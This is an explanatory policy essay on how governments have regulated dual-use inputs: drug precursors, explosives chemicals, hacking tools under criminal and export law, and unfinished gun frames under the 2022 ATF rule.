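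The 2005 act took effect in two stages during 2006. From April, a customer could buy no more than 3.6 grams of the precursor a day and 9 grams a month. From the autumn, shops had to keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check each buyer's photo identification and record the sale in a logbook. These checks applied to everyone buying the medicine for a cold, so that police could look for a small number of drug makers.

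### The supply shock of 1995

The government had its clearest success while it still focused on wholesalers. Between May and December 1995, the DEA seized more than 25 tonnes of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from three companies. According to records in one case, a single manufacturer had bought about 191 tonnes in 17 months, most of which had gone to traffickers as tablets. The registration rules in the 1993 act also took effect that August.

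In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Dobkin and Nicosia used this disruption as a natural experiment. Because it was so large and abrupt, the loss of supply probably caused any sharp change in drug use and its harms just afterwards.

| Measure | Change after mid-1995 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Complete within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 percent | Nearly complete within 18 months |
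| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50 percent | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35 percent | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50 percent | Nearly complete within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55 percent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, which counts against the view that methamphetamine drives much of such crime.

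The shock hit the whole country at once, so this design has no unaffected states for comparison. Something else could have changed in the same months, and that becomes more likely over longer periods. But the initial fall was so large and fast that coincidence is an unlikely explanation for it, and other researchers found much the same. A team led by James Cunningham estimated that hospital admissions in California fell by 48 percent and methamphetamine arrests by 51 percent, while arrests for cannabis, heroin and cocaine did not change.

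Traffickers recovered because they could still buy ephedrine abroad and unregulated pseudoephedrine tablets in the United States. In 1994 customs officers at Dallas airport had seized two consignments of ephedrine, 5.7 tonnes in all, addressed to Mexican firms that did not exist. Investigators found that they were part of a series of shipments, totalling more than 70 tonnes, that a Czech producer had sold through three Swiss companies. India and the Czech Republic later tightened their export controls.

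Dobkin and Nicosia thought this was possibly the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. They attributed the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and doubted that it would be easy to repeat with cocaine or heroin, in a passage Shostack reproduces in *It's hard to change a market*. Even so, the action against a handful of companies was worthwhile, because fewer people were in hospital for about a year.

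### Limits at the pharmacy counter

States began restricting retail sales in 2004, before the federal law, and 35 had done so by 2006. In 2005, DEA testimony to Congress cited early declines in laboratory seizures of 51 percent in Oklahoma over twelve months and about 42 percent in Oregon over four months.

However, seizures were already falling nationally before most of these laws took effect, so a before-and-after comparison overstates the laws' effect. Because states acted in different months, Dobkin and colleagues could compare the change in each state with the change in states that had not yet acted. Before the laws, police in an average state found 13.9 laboratories a month. The laws reduced that number by about five, or 36 percent.

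The number of laboratories may have fallen by more than the number of discoveries. Some police forces visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks, so they may have been finding a greater share of the laboratories that remained. If the number of laboratories halves while the chance of finding each one rises by a tenth, discoveries fall by only 45 percent.

But methamphetamine did not become scarcer. Its price had averaged $49 a gram, and estimates of the laws' effect ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, none statistically distinguishable from zero. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all. The laws had no detectable effect on drug arrests or on positive tests among hospital patients. The estimated effect on workplace drug test results was almost exactly zero, and precise enough to rule out a change of more than a tenth, but those data stopped in April 2006 and so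 provide little evidence about the states that acted last.

Large pharmacy chains planned to impose the limits nationwide in the summer of 2005, which would have blurred the difference between states. The economists repeated the analysis on the 22 states that had acted earlier and got similar results.

The most likely explanation is that the laws affected the wrong part of the market. They reduced production capacity within a state by about 26 percent, according to the same study, but the DEA estimated that small and medium-sized domestic laboratories supplied only 35 percent of American consumption in 2004. The reduction therefore amounted to about 9 percent of the supply, which Mexican producers could replace. The laws still did some good, because home laboratories poison and burn the people who live in and near them.

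Researchers disagree about whether the retail limits had wider benefits. D'Este, an economist at the University of Warwick, argues that they capped the epidemic and reduced associated crime. That is hard to reconcile with unchanged drug test results, unless the laboratories themselves attract crime.

Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription. Cunningham's team found no effect on laboratory seizures in Oregon, where earlier store rules had already cut them, but found that seizures fell by 50 percent in Mississippi. Another group, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, also concluded that prescription laws could reduce the number of small laboratories. They found no evidence of an effect on prices and thought use was unlikely to change much, because production could move out of state.

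In its official history, the DEA (2026) credits the 2005 act and the agency's own operations with contributing to a substantial decline in domestic production and use. The evidence supports the claim about production. Use did fall, as the share of hospital patients testing positive for amphetamine stopped rising in late 2005 and was back to its early-2002 level by the end of 2007. But it fell across the country, whether or not a state had just introduced limits. Mexico began to cut its pseudoephedrine imports in November 2005, which fits the timing of the decline at least as well.

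### Large producers and other ingredients

*The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviewed twelve studies by Cunningham's team, covering 26 regulations in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Federal controls on wholesale trade were generally followed by large falls in methamphetamine purity, hospital admissions and arrests. The four federal controls on retail sales had little or no effect on measures of use.

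In March 2007 Mexican authorities acted against Unimed Pharm Chem, which they accused of importing pseudoephedrine illegally, and seized more than $200 million in cash. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell by 56 percent in Mexico and 48 percent in Texas. After Mexico banned ephedrine and pseudoephedrine for almost all purposes in 2008, admissions fell by only 15 percent in Mexico and did not measurably change in Texas. Closing one large supplier seems to have reduced admissions more than banning the ingredients did, though the ban came later, when there was less supply left to remove.

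These estimates are less certain than those for 1995. Mexico introduced several measures within three years, which makes their effects hard to separate. Giommoni points out that the team dated the start of the Mexican restrictions to January 2005 in one study and November 2005 in two others. In Canada, hospital admissions rose by about a fifth after two of the regulations, the opposite of the intended effect. The team also found that US street prices for cocaine responded to chemical controls immediately, although cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian field to an American street. Giommoni considers the findings on US methamphetamine rules in the 1990s convincing and wants better evidence for the rest.

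Mexican producers also changed their ingredients. Methamphetamine has a more potent and a less potent form, and starting from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine yields mostly the potent one. After Mexico restricted both chemicals, the potent form became less common in samples seized in the United States, and weaker mixtures became more common. Controlling materials can therefore reduce harm even when producers find a substitute, at least until they learn to use it well.

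Substitution is a bigger problem with newer synthetic drugs. Midgette and Reuter (2024) write that these drugs are harder to police than plant-based ones partly because they have many substitute precursors, cost little and are hard to detect. Smugglers need to move very little of the opioid fentanyl because it is so strong that two milligrams can kill. According to DEA (2026), new source countries, mainly Mexico and China, had made the supply harder to track by 2019. Rules that list chemicals by name have trouble keeping up with substitutes. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the EU's existing drug-precursor rules.

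Ingredient control has therefore worked best against an input that few firms make and that has only poor substitutes. Policymakers have since looked for similar inputs in other fields, such as the reagents that DNA synthesis machines use up and the chips that train AI models. Even with methamphetamine, the gains came mostly from watching a few large traders. According to the DEA (2005), an operation in Seattle that targeted five wholesalers cut reported sales of grey-market pseudoephedrine tablets by 95 percent. No scheme that relied on logbooks in thousands of shops has had a comparable result.

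### Explosives: spotting the unusual buyer

Many chemicals that bombers could use are common products with thousands of sellers, so governments cannot rely on a few wholesalers to control them. Instead, sellers have to notice suspicious customers. This is harder than with drugs, because drug makers buy repeatedly while a bomber may buy only once. Governments can also tolerate much less diversion to bombers than to drug makers, because a single successful attack can kill many people.

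The European Union deals with this by making dangerous purchases easier to spot. Its first regulation, in 2013, restricted public access to certain chemicals but let member states grant access through licences and other schemes. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced it and has applied since February 2021. A farmer or manufacturer can still buy restricted substances for work, but the seller must check the customer's identity and need. A private buyer needs a licence, where their country offers one, and the authorities must first screen the applicant for security risks, including with a criminal background check. Sellers must report suspicious transactions, and so must online marketplaces, according to EUbusiness' *Stricter EU rules against homemade explosives into force*. The new rules also added sulphuric acid and ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, to the restricted list.

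The rule relies on telling two groups of customers apart. A fertiliser order from a farm is normal, but the same order from a city flat is a reason to call the police. An order is a weaker signal when hobbyists and tradespeople buy the same small bottle.

There is much less evidence about the results of controls on explosives precursors than for methamphetamine. In proposing the new regulation, the European Commission (2018) reported that the amount of explosives precursors on sale to the public had fallen since 2013. This shows that shops complied, but not how many attacks the rules prevented. Because such attacks are rare, a few years without one would prove little. The regulation scheduled an evaluation for 2 February 2026 (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2019/1148*).

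### The unfinished American rules

The United States passed a law on ammonium nitrate before the EU adopted its regulations, but has never put it into practice. A bomb made with the fertiliser killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. In December 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate sales of the fertiliser. The department proposed a scheme in 2011. According to DHS's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, every buyer and seller would have to register, and officials would screen them for links to terrorism before issuing the number they needed to trade.

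DHS never issued a final rule. It published a technical assessment by Sandia National Laboratories in 2019 and still listed the scheme as a proposed rule in early 2024. By September 2025, DHS's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) listed it under "Long-Term Actions", a category for rules that an agency does not expect to advance within a year. Under the U.S. Code, the law's main prohibitions start only six months after a final rule, so the federal duty that Congress created in 2007 does not yet bind any buyer or seller.

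A second programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, did operate for 16 years. DHS introduced it in 2007 to protect chemicals where companies stored them. By 2023 officials had designated about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical sites as high-risk, mainly because of the amounts they held. Those sites had to meet 18 security standards on matters such as fences, computer security and background checks, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

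The programme ended more by accident than by decision. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate before the summer recess (Axios, *So long CFATS for now*, 2023), and the programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. In January 2025 the government also withdrew a planned update of the rules from White House review (Chemical Facility Security News, 2025).

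The programme had still not returned in September 2026, when Congress's audit office, the GAO, published *Chemical Security*. Companies and officials told the auditors that the worst loss was the vetting of staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot check themselves. The programme had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or one in 38,000. The vetting cost the federal government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. Whether that was good value depends on whether even one of the 13 was planning an attack, which a place on the watchlist does not prove.

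GAO recommended that the responsible agency find a way to offer vetting to companies that wanted it. DHS refused, noting that the old programme's legal framework had expired. It would also have had fewer people to do the work, because the number of active staff supporting chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 in September 2025. Officials had not assessed how the programme's end affected security, and they no longer kept its inspection data in a form that the auditors could use.

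## Hacking tools, 1986 to 2026: banning the tool or punishing its misuse

Someone who wants to break into a computer may need only a laptop and a free program, unlike a methamphetamine maker, who has to keep buying ingredients. The people who protect computers need the same kinds of hacking programs.

Many companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses they find. Testers imitate intruders, so they use much the same software. Nmap, a free program that lists the machines on a network and the services they run, is a standard tool for administrators, and intruders often use it before an attack. Nobody can tell by examining the program whether the person using it has the network owner's permission.

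Governments have tried two kinds of criminal law against hacking. A misuse law punishes people who enter or damage a computer without permission. A tool law punishes people who make, supply or obtain a hacking program for criminal purposes, so it restricts information and applies before any break-in. From 2013 governments added export controls, and later they took action against particular companies and servers.

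### Punishing the break-in

The main American law against computer misuse is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed the access they have, and obtain information, and it also covers fraud and damage. The Act has no general offence of making or owning a hacking program, but prosecutors can charge a programmer with helping customers to commit crimes. In 2018 a federal court sentenced Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas man who wrote the remote-access program NanoCore, to 33 months in prison for aiding and abetting intrusions. He had admitted knowing that some of his buyers meant to use it illegally.

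The hardest question under a misuse law is what counts as permission. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for his work. In June 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The majority held that a person exceeds authorised access by opening files or databases that are off limits to them, not by opening permitted ones for a bad reason.

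English judges had faced similar facts. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, describes two police officers who asked an operator to search the national police computer for their private purposes. The court found no unauthorised access, and the House of Lords explained in a later case that the operator had acted within his authority. In the later case, the Lords held that an employee who opened customer accounts not assigned to her could be guilty.

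*Van Buren* helped security researchers because prosecutors had sometimes treated breaking a website's terms of use as a federal crime. But the court did not decide whether a contract can put a file off limits or only a technical barrier can.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner does not qualify. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing a researcher under the Act, and a later administration could withdraw it.

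### Punishing the tool

The Budapest Convention of 2001, the first international treaty on cybercrime, requires countries to have laws against misuse and, under Article 6, against hacking tools. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, its drafters feared that demand for these tools would create a black market, and they wanted to stop dangerous acts "at the source". A 1929 treaty had taken a similar approach to counterfeit money.

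The drafters argued at length about dual-use programs. Banning only programs designed exclusively for crime would have been almost impossible to enforce, because prosecutors could rarely prove that a program had no other purpose, while banning any program a criminal might use would have made guilt depend entirely on the owner's intent. They settled on covering programs designed or adapted "primarily" to commit an offence. The accused must also intend that someone use the program to commit an offence, and the article exempts authorised testing. Countries can opt out of most of the article, as long as they punish the distribution of passwords and other access codes.

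Britain and Germany wrote their own versions, which differ mainly in what the accused must have intended or known.

| Law | What it punishes | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, United States | Entering a computer without authorisation | Intent to gain access |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Making, supplying, obtaining or possessing a program designed primarily for an offence | Direct intent that someone use it for an offence |
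| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A, United Kingdom | Making, supplying or obtaining any "article" for an offence | Intent or, for a supplier, belief that an offence is likely |
| Criminal Code, section 202c, Germany | Making, supplying or obtaining a program whose purpose is an offence | Expecting that someone may use it for an offence, and accepting that |

Parliament added section 3A in 2006. The original text, *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse offences*, covered people who obtained a tool only if they intended to supply it to others. The current text, *Computer misuse offences*, also covers people who obtain a tool to commit an offence themselves.

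The British law does not require that a program be designed primarily for crime. Its wording could therefore cover a person who publishes a tool for defenders but believes that a stranger will probably misuse it. To prevent this, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the developer made the program solely to commit an offence, whether legitimate sellers offer it, and whether many people use it lawfully. They should also consider whether the accused gave it to a closed, vetted list of professionals or posted it openly. This last factor counts against free software, which is always posted openly, although Nmap would do well on the others. Neither suspecting misuse nor merely possessing a tool is enough for guilt.

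Germany's section 202c took effect in August 2007, with a maximum sentence of one year. Three people challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court. One managed a security firm whose testers used attack programs from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a Berlin computer science professor who gave Nmap and similar programs to students. He assumed a few would misuse the software, and had heard of some who did. The third was a Linux user who worried that installing Nmap might itself be a crime.

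In May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints because the law did not apply to them. Its decision, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), narrowed the law considerably. The law covers a program only if someone developed or modified it intending to commit an offence, and if that intention is outwardly visible, for instance in the program's design or advertising. It is not enough for a program to be suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime, so the professor and the Linux user were protected.

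The forum programs might well meet this test, since whoever wrote them probably intended them for crime. But the testers were not preparing an offence, because their clients had agreed to the attack. A teacher who gave real malware to students might be less safe, because under the court's reading an offender need only expect criminal use and accept it.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that the law had left researchers and companies unsure what was legal. It also argued that the law mainly hindered people improving security, since criminals could still get the programs online and from abroad. The ruling did not remove all the uncertainty. In January 2013, a draft amendment to a Bundestag commission's report still referred to uncertainty at security firms and universities (Bundestag, 2013).

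Prosecutions are rare under either type of law, and statistics usually do not separate the two. The law firm RPC counted 47 prosecutions under the whole Computer Misuse Act in 2017, fewer than one for every 20,000 offences, based on the official crime survey's estimate of more than a million computer misuse offences a year in England and Wales. This ratio understates the police effort because some cases can be charged under other laws. The Crown Prosecution Service advises prosecutors to consider whichever charge carries the higher sentence, and supplying a tool for fraud can bring ten years in prison, compared with two for supplying a tool for hacking.

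When prosecutors do use section 3A, they may bring it alongside other charges. Lewys Martin pleaded guilty to a section 3A offence and to offences over attacks on the websites of Kent Police and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. He was sentenced to two years, but the sentence does not show whether the tool charge affected it.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Neither kind of law did much to restrict companies that legally sold spyware to foreign police forces. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and activists found that governments in countries such as Libya and Bahrain were using European surveillance products against dissidents. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 countries then coordinated their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added a control on "intrusion software".

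To meet the definition, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the way a program ran so that the program would carry out instructions from outside.

The control covered the systems and programs that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. A company selling the control console abroad would therefore be exporting a controlled item, but a dissident who flew abroad with an infected phone would not. A further clause covering "technology" for developing intrusion software caused trouble, because researchers may have to supply that kind of information when they explain to a software company how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

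In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required a licence to export hacking tools to any country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused a licence for products that included zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. The department received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. A company with engineers in several countries shares details of flaws among them every day, and many of those exchanges could have needed a licence. Delay would also have been dangerous, because a licence could take weeks and criminals can start exploiting a flaw within days.

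Human-rights groups that wanted controls on spyware asked for narrower wording too. Similar rules had already affected research elsewhere. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version was difficult to comply with.

The department did not adopt its proposal, and the United States asked the other Wassenaar members for changes. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology shared as part of vulnerability disclosure (telling the people responsible for a product about a flaw) or cyber incident response. They also narrowed the software control to programs for commanding and controlling intrusion software.

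The American rule of October 2021, which took effect the following March, added a broad exception that lets companies send most of these items to most countries without applying for a licence. They still need one for countries under embargo, for many government customers in countries that raise security concerns, and for any buyer they know or have reason to know will use the item to break into systems without permission. The researchers had won most of their argument. As with encryption, the need for a licence now depends mainly on the customer rather than on the information being exported.

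The control has done little to stop abuse where the licensing government approves of the sale. Italy gave the spyware firm Hacking Team a general licence and revoked it in 2016, after leaked documents showed that the firm's customers included Sudan and Ethiopia. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar but follows its lists, and its defence ministry licensed exports by NSO Group, the country's best-known spyware company.

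### Action against named sellers

NSO sells Pegasus, which can read the messages on a target's phone and switch on its microphone. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO, its Israeli rival Candiru and two other firms on its Entity List. American companies now need a licence to supply them with hardware, software or services, which officials normally refuse. The listing makes it harder for NSO to buy what it needs and serves as a warning to banks and customers, but it does not ban the sale of Pegasus.

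The listing hurt NSO: in August 2022 the company said it would cut about 100 jobs, and its chief executive stepped down. But it kept operating, and in October 2025 it confirmed that American investors had bought control of it. Other sellers have also survived. The United States listed the Intellexa group in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions on it in 2024, but researchers found new activity by its Predator spyware in 2025.

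WhatsApp sued NSO under the 1986 misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, after attackers used WhatsApp's service to deliver Pegasus to about 1,400 devices. A jury awarded WhatsApp roughly $168 million in May 2025. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, but also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. That order could matter more to NSO than the money, because its customers pay for access to phones, and WhatsApp is one of the most popular applications on them.

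The Pall Mall Process, led by Britain and France, produced a code of practice in April 2025 for governments that buy and regulate commercial hacking tools. Governments that follow it use the tools only under legal oversight, license exports with human rights in mind and favour responsible vendors when they buy. More than twenty states initially supported the code, though Israel was not among them. The code is voluntary. But a spyware company may have only a few dozen customers, all of them governments, so governments' buying rules could affect the trade more than a criminal law aimed at programmers.

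### Flipper Zero and Cobalt Strike

Tools that anyone can buy are harder to control in this way. The Flipper Zero, a pocket-sized device that costs about $170, reads and transmits the signals of key cards, remote controls and garage doors. In February 2024, when thieves were stealing an estimated 90,000 cars a year in Canada, the country's industry minister announced a ban on importing, selling and using such devices and named the Flipper Zero.

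The manufacturer replied that its product could not defeat the changing codes that car keys have used since the 1990s. Security researchers pointed out that thieves were using different, specialised equipment to steal keyless cars. In March the government dropped the idea of a general ban on the Flipper Zero and planned instead to restrict devices used for car theft to legitimate users.

Car thefts in Canada fell by almost a fifth in 2024, according to Équité Association, which investigates crime for insurers. The proposed ban was never imposed, so it cannot explain the fall. Police operations and closer checks at ports are more likely causes. The minister had targeted a well-known gadget without evidence that thieves depended on it.

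Cobalt Strike, a professional product costing several thousand dollars a year, was a better target. Penetration testers use it to simulate an intruder already inside a network. Its maker, Fortra, checks customers before selling to them, but criminals have used pirated copies for years. Microsoft linked ransomware spread with the help of these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The servers that control the pirated copies have recognisable features, so investigators can search the internet for them.

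In March 2023 a federal court in New York let Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group disrupt servers running pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, partly on copyright grounds. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation that reported 690 internet addresses to hosting companies in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of those addresses were no longer running pirated copies.

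Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike it could see had fallen by 80 percent in two years. The company was well placed to measure this, but it also had an interest in a good result. Attacks may not have fallen as much, because some criminals had moved to other frameworks, including Sliver, which is free. The security firm Recorded Future still ranked Cobalt Strike first among misused testing tools in 2024. The action made Cobalt Strike less convenient for criminals, while paying testers could still use it.

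### New treaties and unfinished reforms

More countries are adopting laws against hacking tools. The UN General Assembly adopted a new cybercrime convention in December 2024, and more than sixty countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs forty ratifications to take effect. Its offence covering hacking tools closely follows Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, including the exemption for authorised testing. Rights groups and technology companies objected that the treaty does not require countries to protect researchers who act in good faith without the system owner's permission. Malaysia's parliament has passed a bill to replace its 1997 computer crime law and meet the obligations of both conventions (Sallehuddin and Rahim, 2026, *Malaysian parliament passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better*).

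Britain and Germany, which already have laws on hacking tools, have been working on legal protection for security researchers. In November 2024 the German justice ministry proposed a draft law that would have legalised unauthorised access by someone who needed it to find a security flaw and intended to report it. The governing coalition collapsed the same week, and the next government promised its own reform.

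A German programmer investigating a fault for a client found a password in a company's software that exposed the data of almost 700,000 shoppers. In 2024 a court fined him €3,000 for unauthorised access. Germany's law on hacking tools played no part in the conviction.

After years of pressure from the security industry, the British government announced in the King's Speech of May 2026 that it would amend the Computer Misuse Act. The plans include more power for the police. DLA Piper's *UK* (2026) mentions a new Cyber Crime Risk Order and help for security professionals. In July, ministers expected to make the change in a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*.

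The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that the proposed protection would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, according to people briefed on it. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real, although many system owners ignore reports that lack proof. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify. About 300 people in an industry of nearly 70,000 hold it.

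This would regulate the operator, as a driving licence does, and it would exclude most of the students and hobbyists who report flaws. Accredited researchers would also have to do the tests themselves, and The Record found that the proposal does not address whether a test by an AI agent would count. The Home Office says it is still refining the plan and must balance research against national security. Officials reportedly fear that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry representatives reply that Germany, France and the United States, among others, have less restrictive laws and have reported no such difficulty prosecuting hackers.

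### Who the laws deter

Tool bans may mostly hinder defenders, as the Chaos Computer Club claims, because they deter legitimate testers more than criminals. In Britain, a criminal who plans to damage a company's computers already risks ten years in prison, so another two for obtaining the program adds little. A tester who works with permission otherwise risks nothing, so even a small chance of prosecution may make him stop. In 2007 the developer of KisMac, a program for testing wireless networks, gave up work on it in Germany because of section 202c.

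There is little evidence that tool laws in particular have done widespread damage. *CyberUp reacts to new amendment tabled to Data (Use and Access) Bill* cites a survey in which nearly two-thirds of cyber professionals said the Computer Misuse Act hindered their work. However, the CyberUp Campaign was seeking a change in the law, and the question covered the whole Act, not just its rules on tools. Most of the complaints now before Parliament are about unauthorised access. For example, British researchers may break the law by entering a criminal's server to study an attack, whatever program they use. After the 2009 ruling, German testers also faced more legal risk from the misuse law than from the tool law.

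Supporters of tool laws answer that misuse laws fail when attackers are abroad. English courts can try a foreign hacker if the target was in England, but they first need the hacker in custody, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. They are right, but tool laws have the same weakness, because a programmer who writes hacking tools in Moscow is just as hard to arrest.

Laws against hacking tools are more useful when police can arrest the supplier. Adam Mudd was a teenager in England when he wrote a program for flooding websites with traffic, used it himself and sold access to others. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, attackers used it about 1.7 million times. He received 21 months' detention on appeal. Arresting one supplier like him can cut off many customers, most of whom could not have written the program. That is a good reason to punish people who knowingly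 supply criminals, but it does not justify banning a tool with many lawful users.

Governments have had more success against attackers abroad by disrupting the services those attackers need. Hosting companies removed most of the Cobalt Strike servers within a week, and nobody had to identify or extradite the people who ran them. Criminals can rent new servers, so the takedowns have to continue. Better security at the target works against attackers in any country, and the Council of Europe's report on its own criminal-law treaty calls effective security measures the best way to prevent unauthorised access. Penetration testers help to provide that security, so a tool ban that deters their work even modestly can do more harm than good.

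## Home-built guns and the serialized frame or receiver, 1968 to 2026

A gun is easier to regulate than a hacking program in one respect, because somebody has to make its parts. A pistol has dozens of parts, but US federal law mainly controls the one that holds the firing mechanism, usually called the frame on a handgun and the receiver on a rifle. For decades, almost anyone who wanted a gun needed a finished frame or receiver from a licensed business. Then companies began selling unfinished ones, and buyers could complete a gun at home without a background check or a serial number.

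### Why one part counts as the gun

The Federal Firearms Act of 1938 covered any part of a firearm. By 1968 Congress had concluded that it was impractical to control every small part, so the Gun Control Act of that year covered only the frame or receiver. This was a sensible choice because each gun has only one, so one serial number can identify the gun, and because owners rarely replace it, unlike worn barrels and springs.

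Manufacturers and importers need a licence and must put a serial number on the frame or receiver. Anyone who sells guns as a business also needs a licence and must record each buyer. Since the Brady Act of 1993, dealers have also had to arrange a background check for felony convictions and other bars to owning a gun. Customers can order most parts other than the frame or receiver by post without a check.

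The Act's marking rules apply only to licensed businesses, so people who make guns for their own use need not mark them (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). This exemption mattered little in 1968, when making a frame from raw metal took skill and machinery.

### From a recovered gun to its first buyer

The serial number allows police to trace a gun found at a crime scene. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, runs the country's only tracing centre. A typical trace has four steps:

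1. The police send the centre the gun's make, model and serial number.
2. The centre asks the manufacturer or importer which wholesaler received the gun.
3. The wholesaler names the shop that bought it.
4. The shop looks up the form that the first retail buyer filled in, and gives the centre the buyer's name.

The trace usually ends there because federal law does not require private owners to record a resale. Detectives have to ask the first buyer what happened to the gun.

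Federal law forbids a national register of gun owners, so dealers keep the records until they close. The records then go to ATF, which can search them by serial number but not by name. The system therefore depends on tens of thousands of shops keeping old paperwork. In 2026 ATF proposed letting dealers destroy records after 20 or 30 years and destroying its own copies from closed shops on a similar schedule.

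ATF argues that old records matter less each year because older guns make up a falling share of traces and have often changed hands privately. But Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published on a website run by the gun-control group Everytown, reports that more than 50,000 traces in 2025 relied on records over 20 years old from closed dealers.

### Kits that stopped short of the definition

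The 1968 Act does not define "frame or receiver". ATF took it to mean a part that had reached a certain stage of manufacture, and treated anything less complete as a piece of metal or plastic. Companies began selling parts that were just short of that stage. The trade called them "80 percent" frames or receivers, a term with no legal meaning. Some came in kits with the other parts of the gun and the tools to finish it.

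Kit buyers did not fill in a federal form or go through a background check. The finished gun had no serial number for police to trace if they recovered it. The best-known supplier was Polymer80, a Nevada company whose "Buy Build Shoot" kit contained everything needed for a working pistol. Sellers were using a gap in the law much like the 1988 exemption for ephedrine tablets.

Many buyers were hobbyists who could have passed a background check. But the kits also suited people who could not buy a handgun from a dealer, such as convicted felons and teenagers. According to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, guns made from kits were used in two shootings in September 2018, one at a workplace in Wisconsin and one targeting a border patrol agent in San Diego.

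### The 2022 rule

An ATF rule that took effect on 24 August 2022 changed the definition of a firearm to include kits that someone can readily turn into a working gun. It also changed the definition of a frame or receiver to include partly complete ones that someone can readily finish. Anyone who sells these products as a business needs a licence, and must mark them, check buyers and keep records. The rule does not cover unformed blocks of metal or other raw materials.

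"Readily" means by a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the quickest or easiest. The rule lists eight factors for deciding whether a process qualifies.

| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Time | How long does it take to finish the item? |
| Ease | How difficult is the work? |
| Expertise | What knowledge and skill does it take? |
| Equipment | What tools does it take? |
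| Availability of parts | Does the job need other parts, and how easy are they to get? |
| Expense | How much does it cost? |
| Scope | How much of the item has to change? |
| Feasibility | Would the work damage the item or make it malfunction? |

A company can ask ATF to classify a product. Along with the product, it must submit any templates, jigs (guides that hold a part and show where to work on it), instructions and marketing material that it supplies to customers. ATF can consider these, so the same piece of plastic may be a firearm when sold with a jig but not when sold alone. The rule also cancelled ATF's earlier decisions that particular unfinished frames were not firearms.

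The rule did not ban home-built guns or require their owners to mark them. A licensed dealer who takes in an unmarked one must mark it within seven days, or before passing it on if that is sooner. Dealers had 60 days to mark those already in stock. The rule therefore affects existing unmarked guns only if they reach a dealer.

### Bondi v. VanDerStok

Before the rule took effect, owners and companies sued in Texas, arguing that ATF had rewritten an Act of Congress. Judge Reed O'Connor agreed and struck down the rule in 2023. The regional federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, agreed with him about the definitions. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by seven votes to two on 26 March 2025.

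The plaintiffs brought a facial challenge, attacking the definitions as a whole instead of their application to a particular product. To win, the government had to show only that the 1968 Act covered some of the kits and unfinished frames in the rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, began with an easy example, a Polymer80 kit that a person could assemble in about 20 minutes with common tools.

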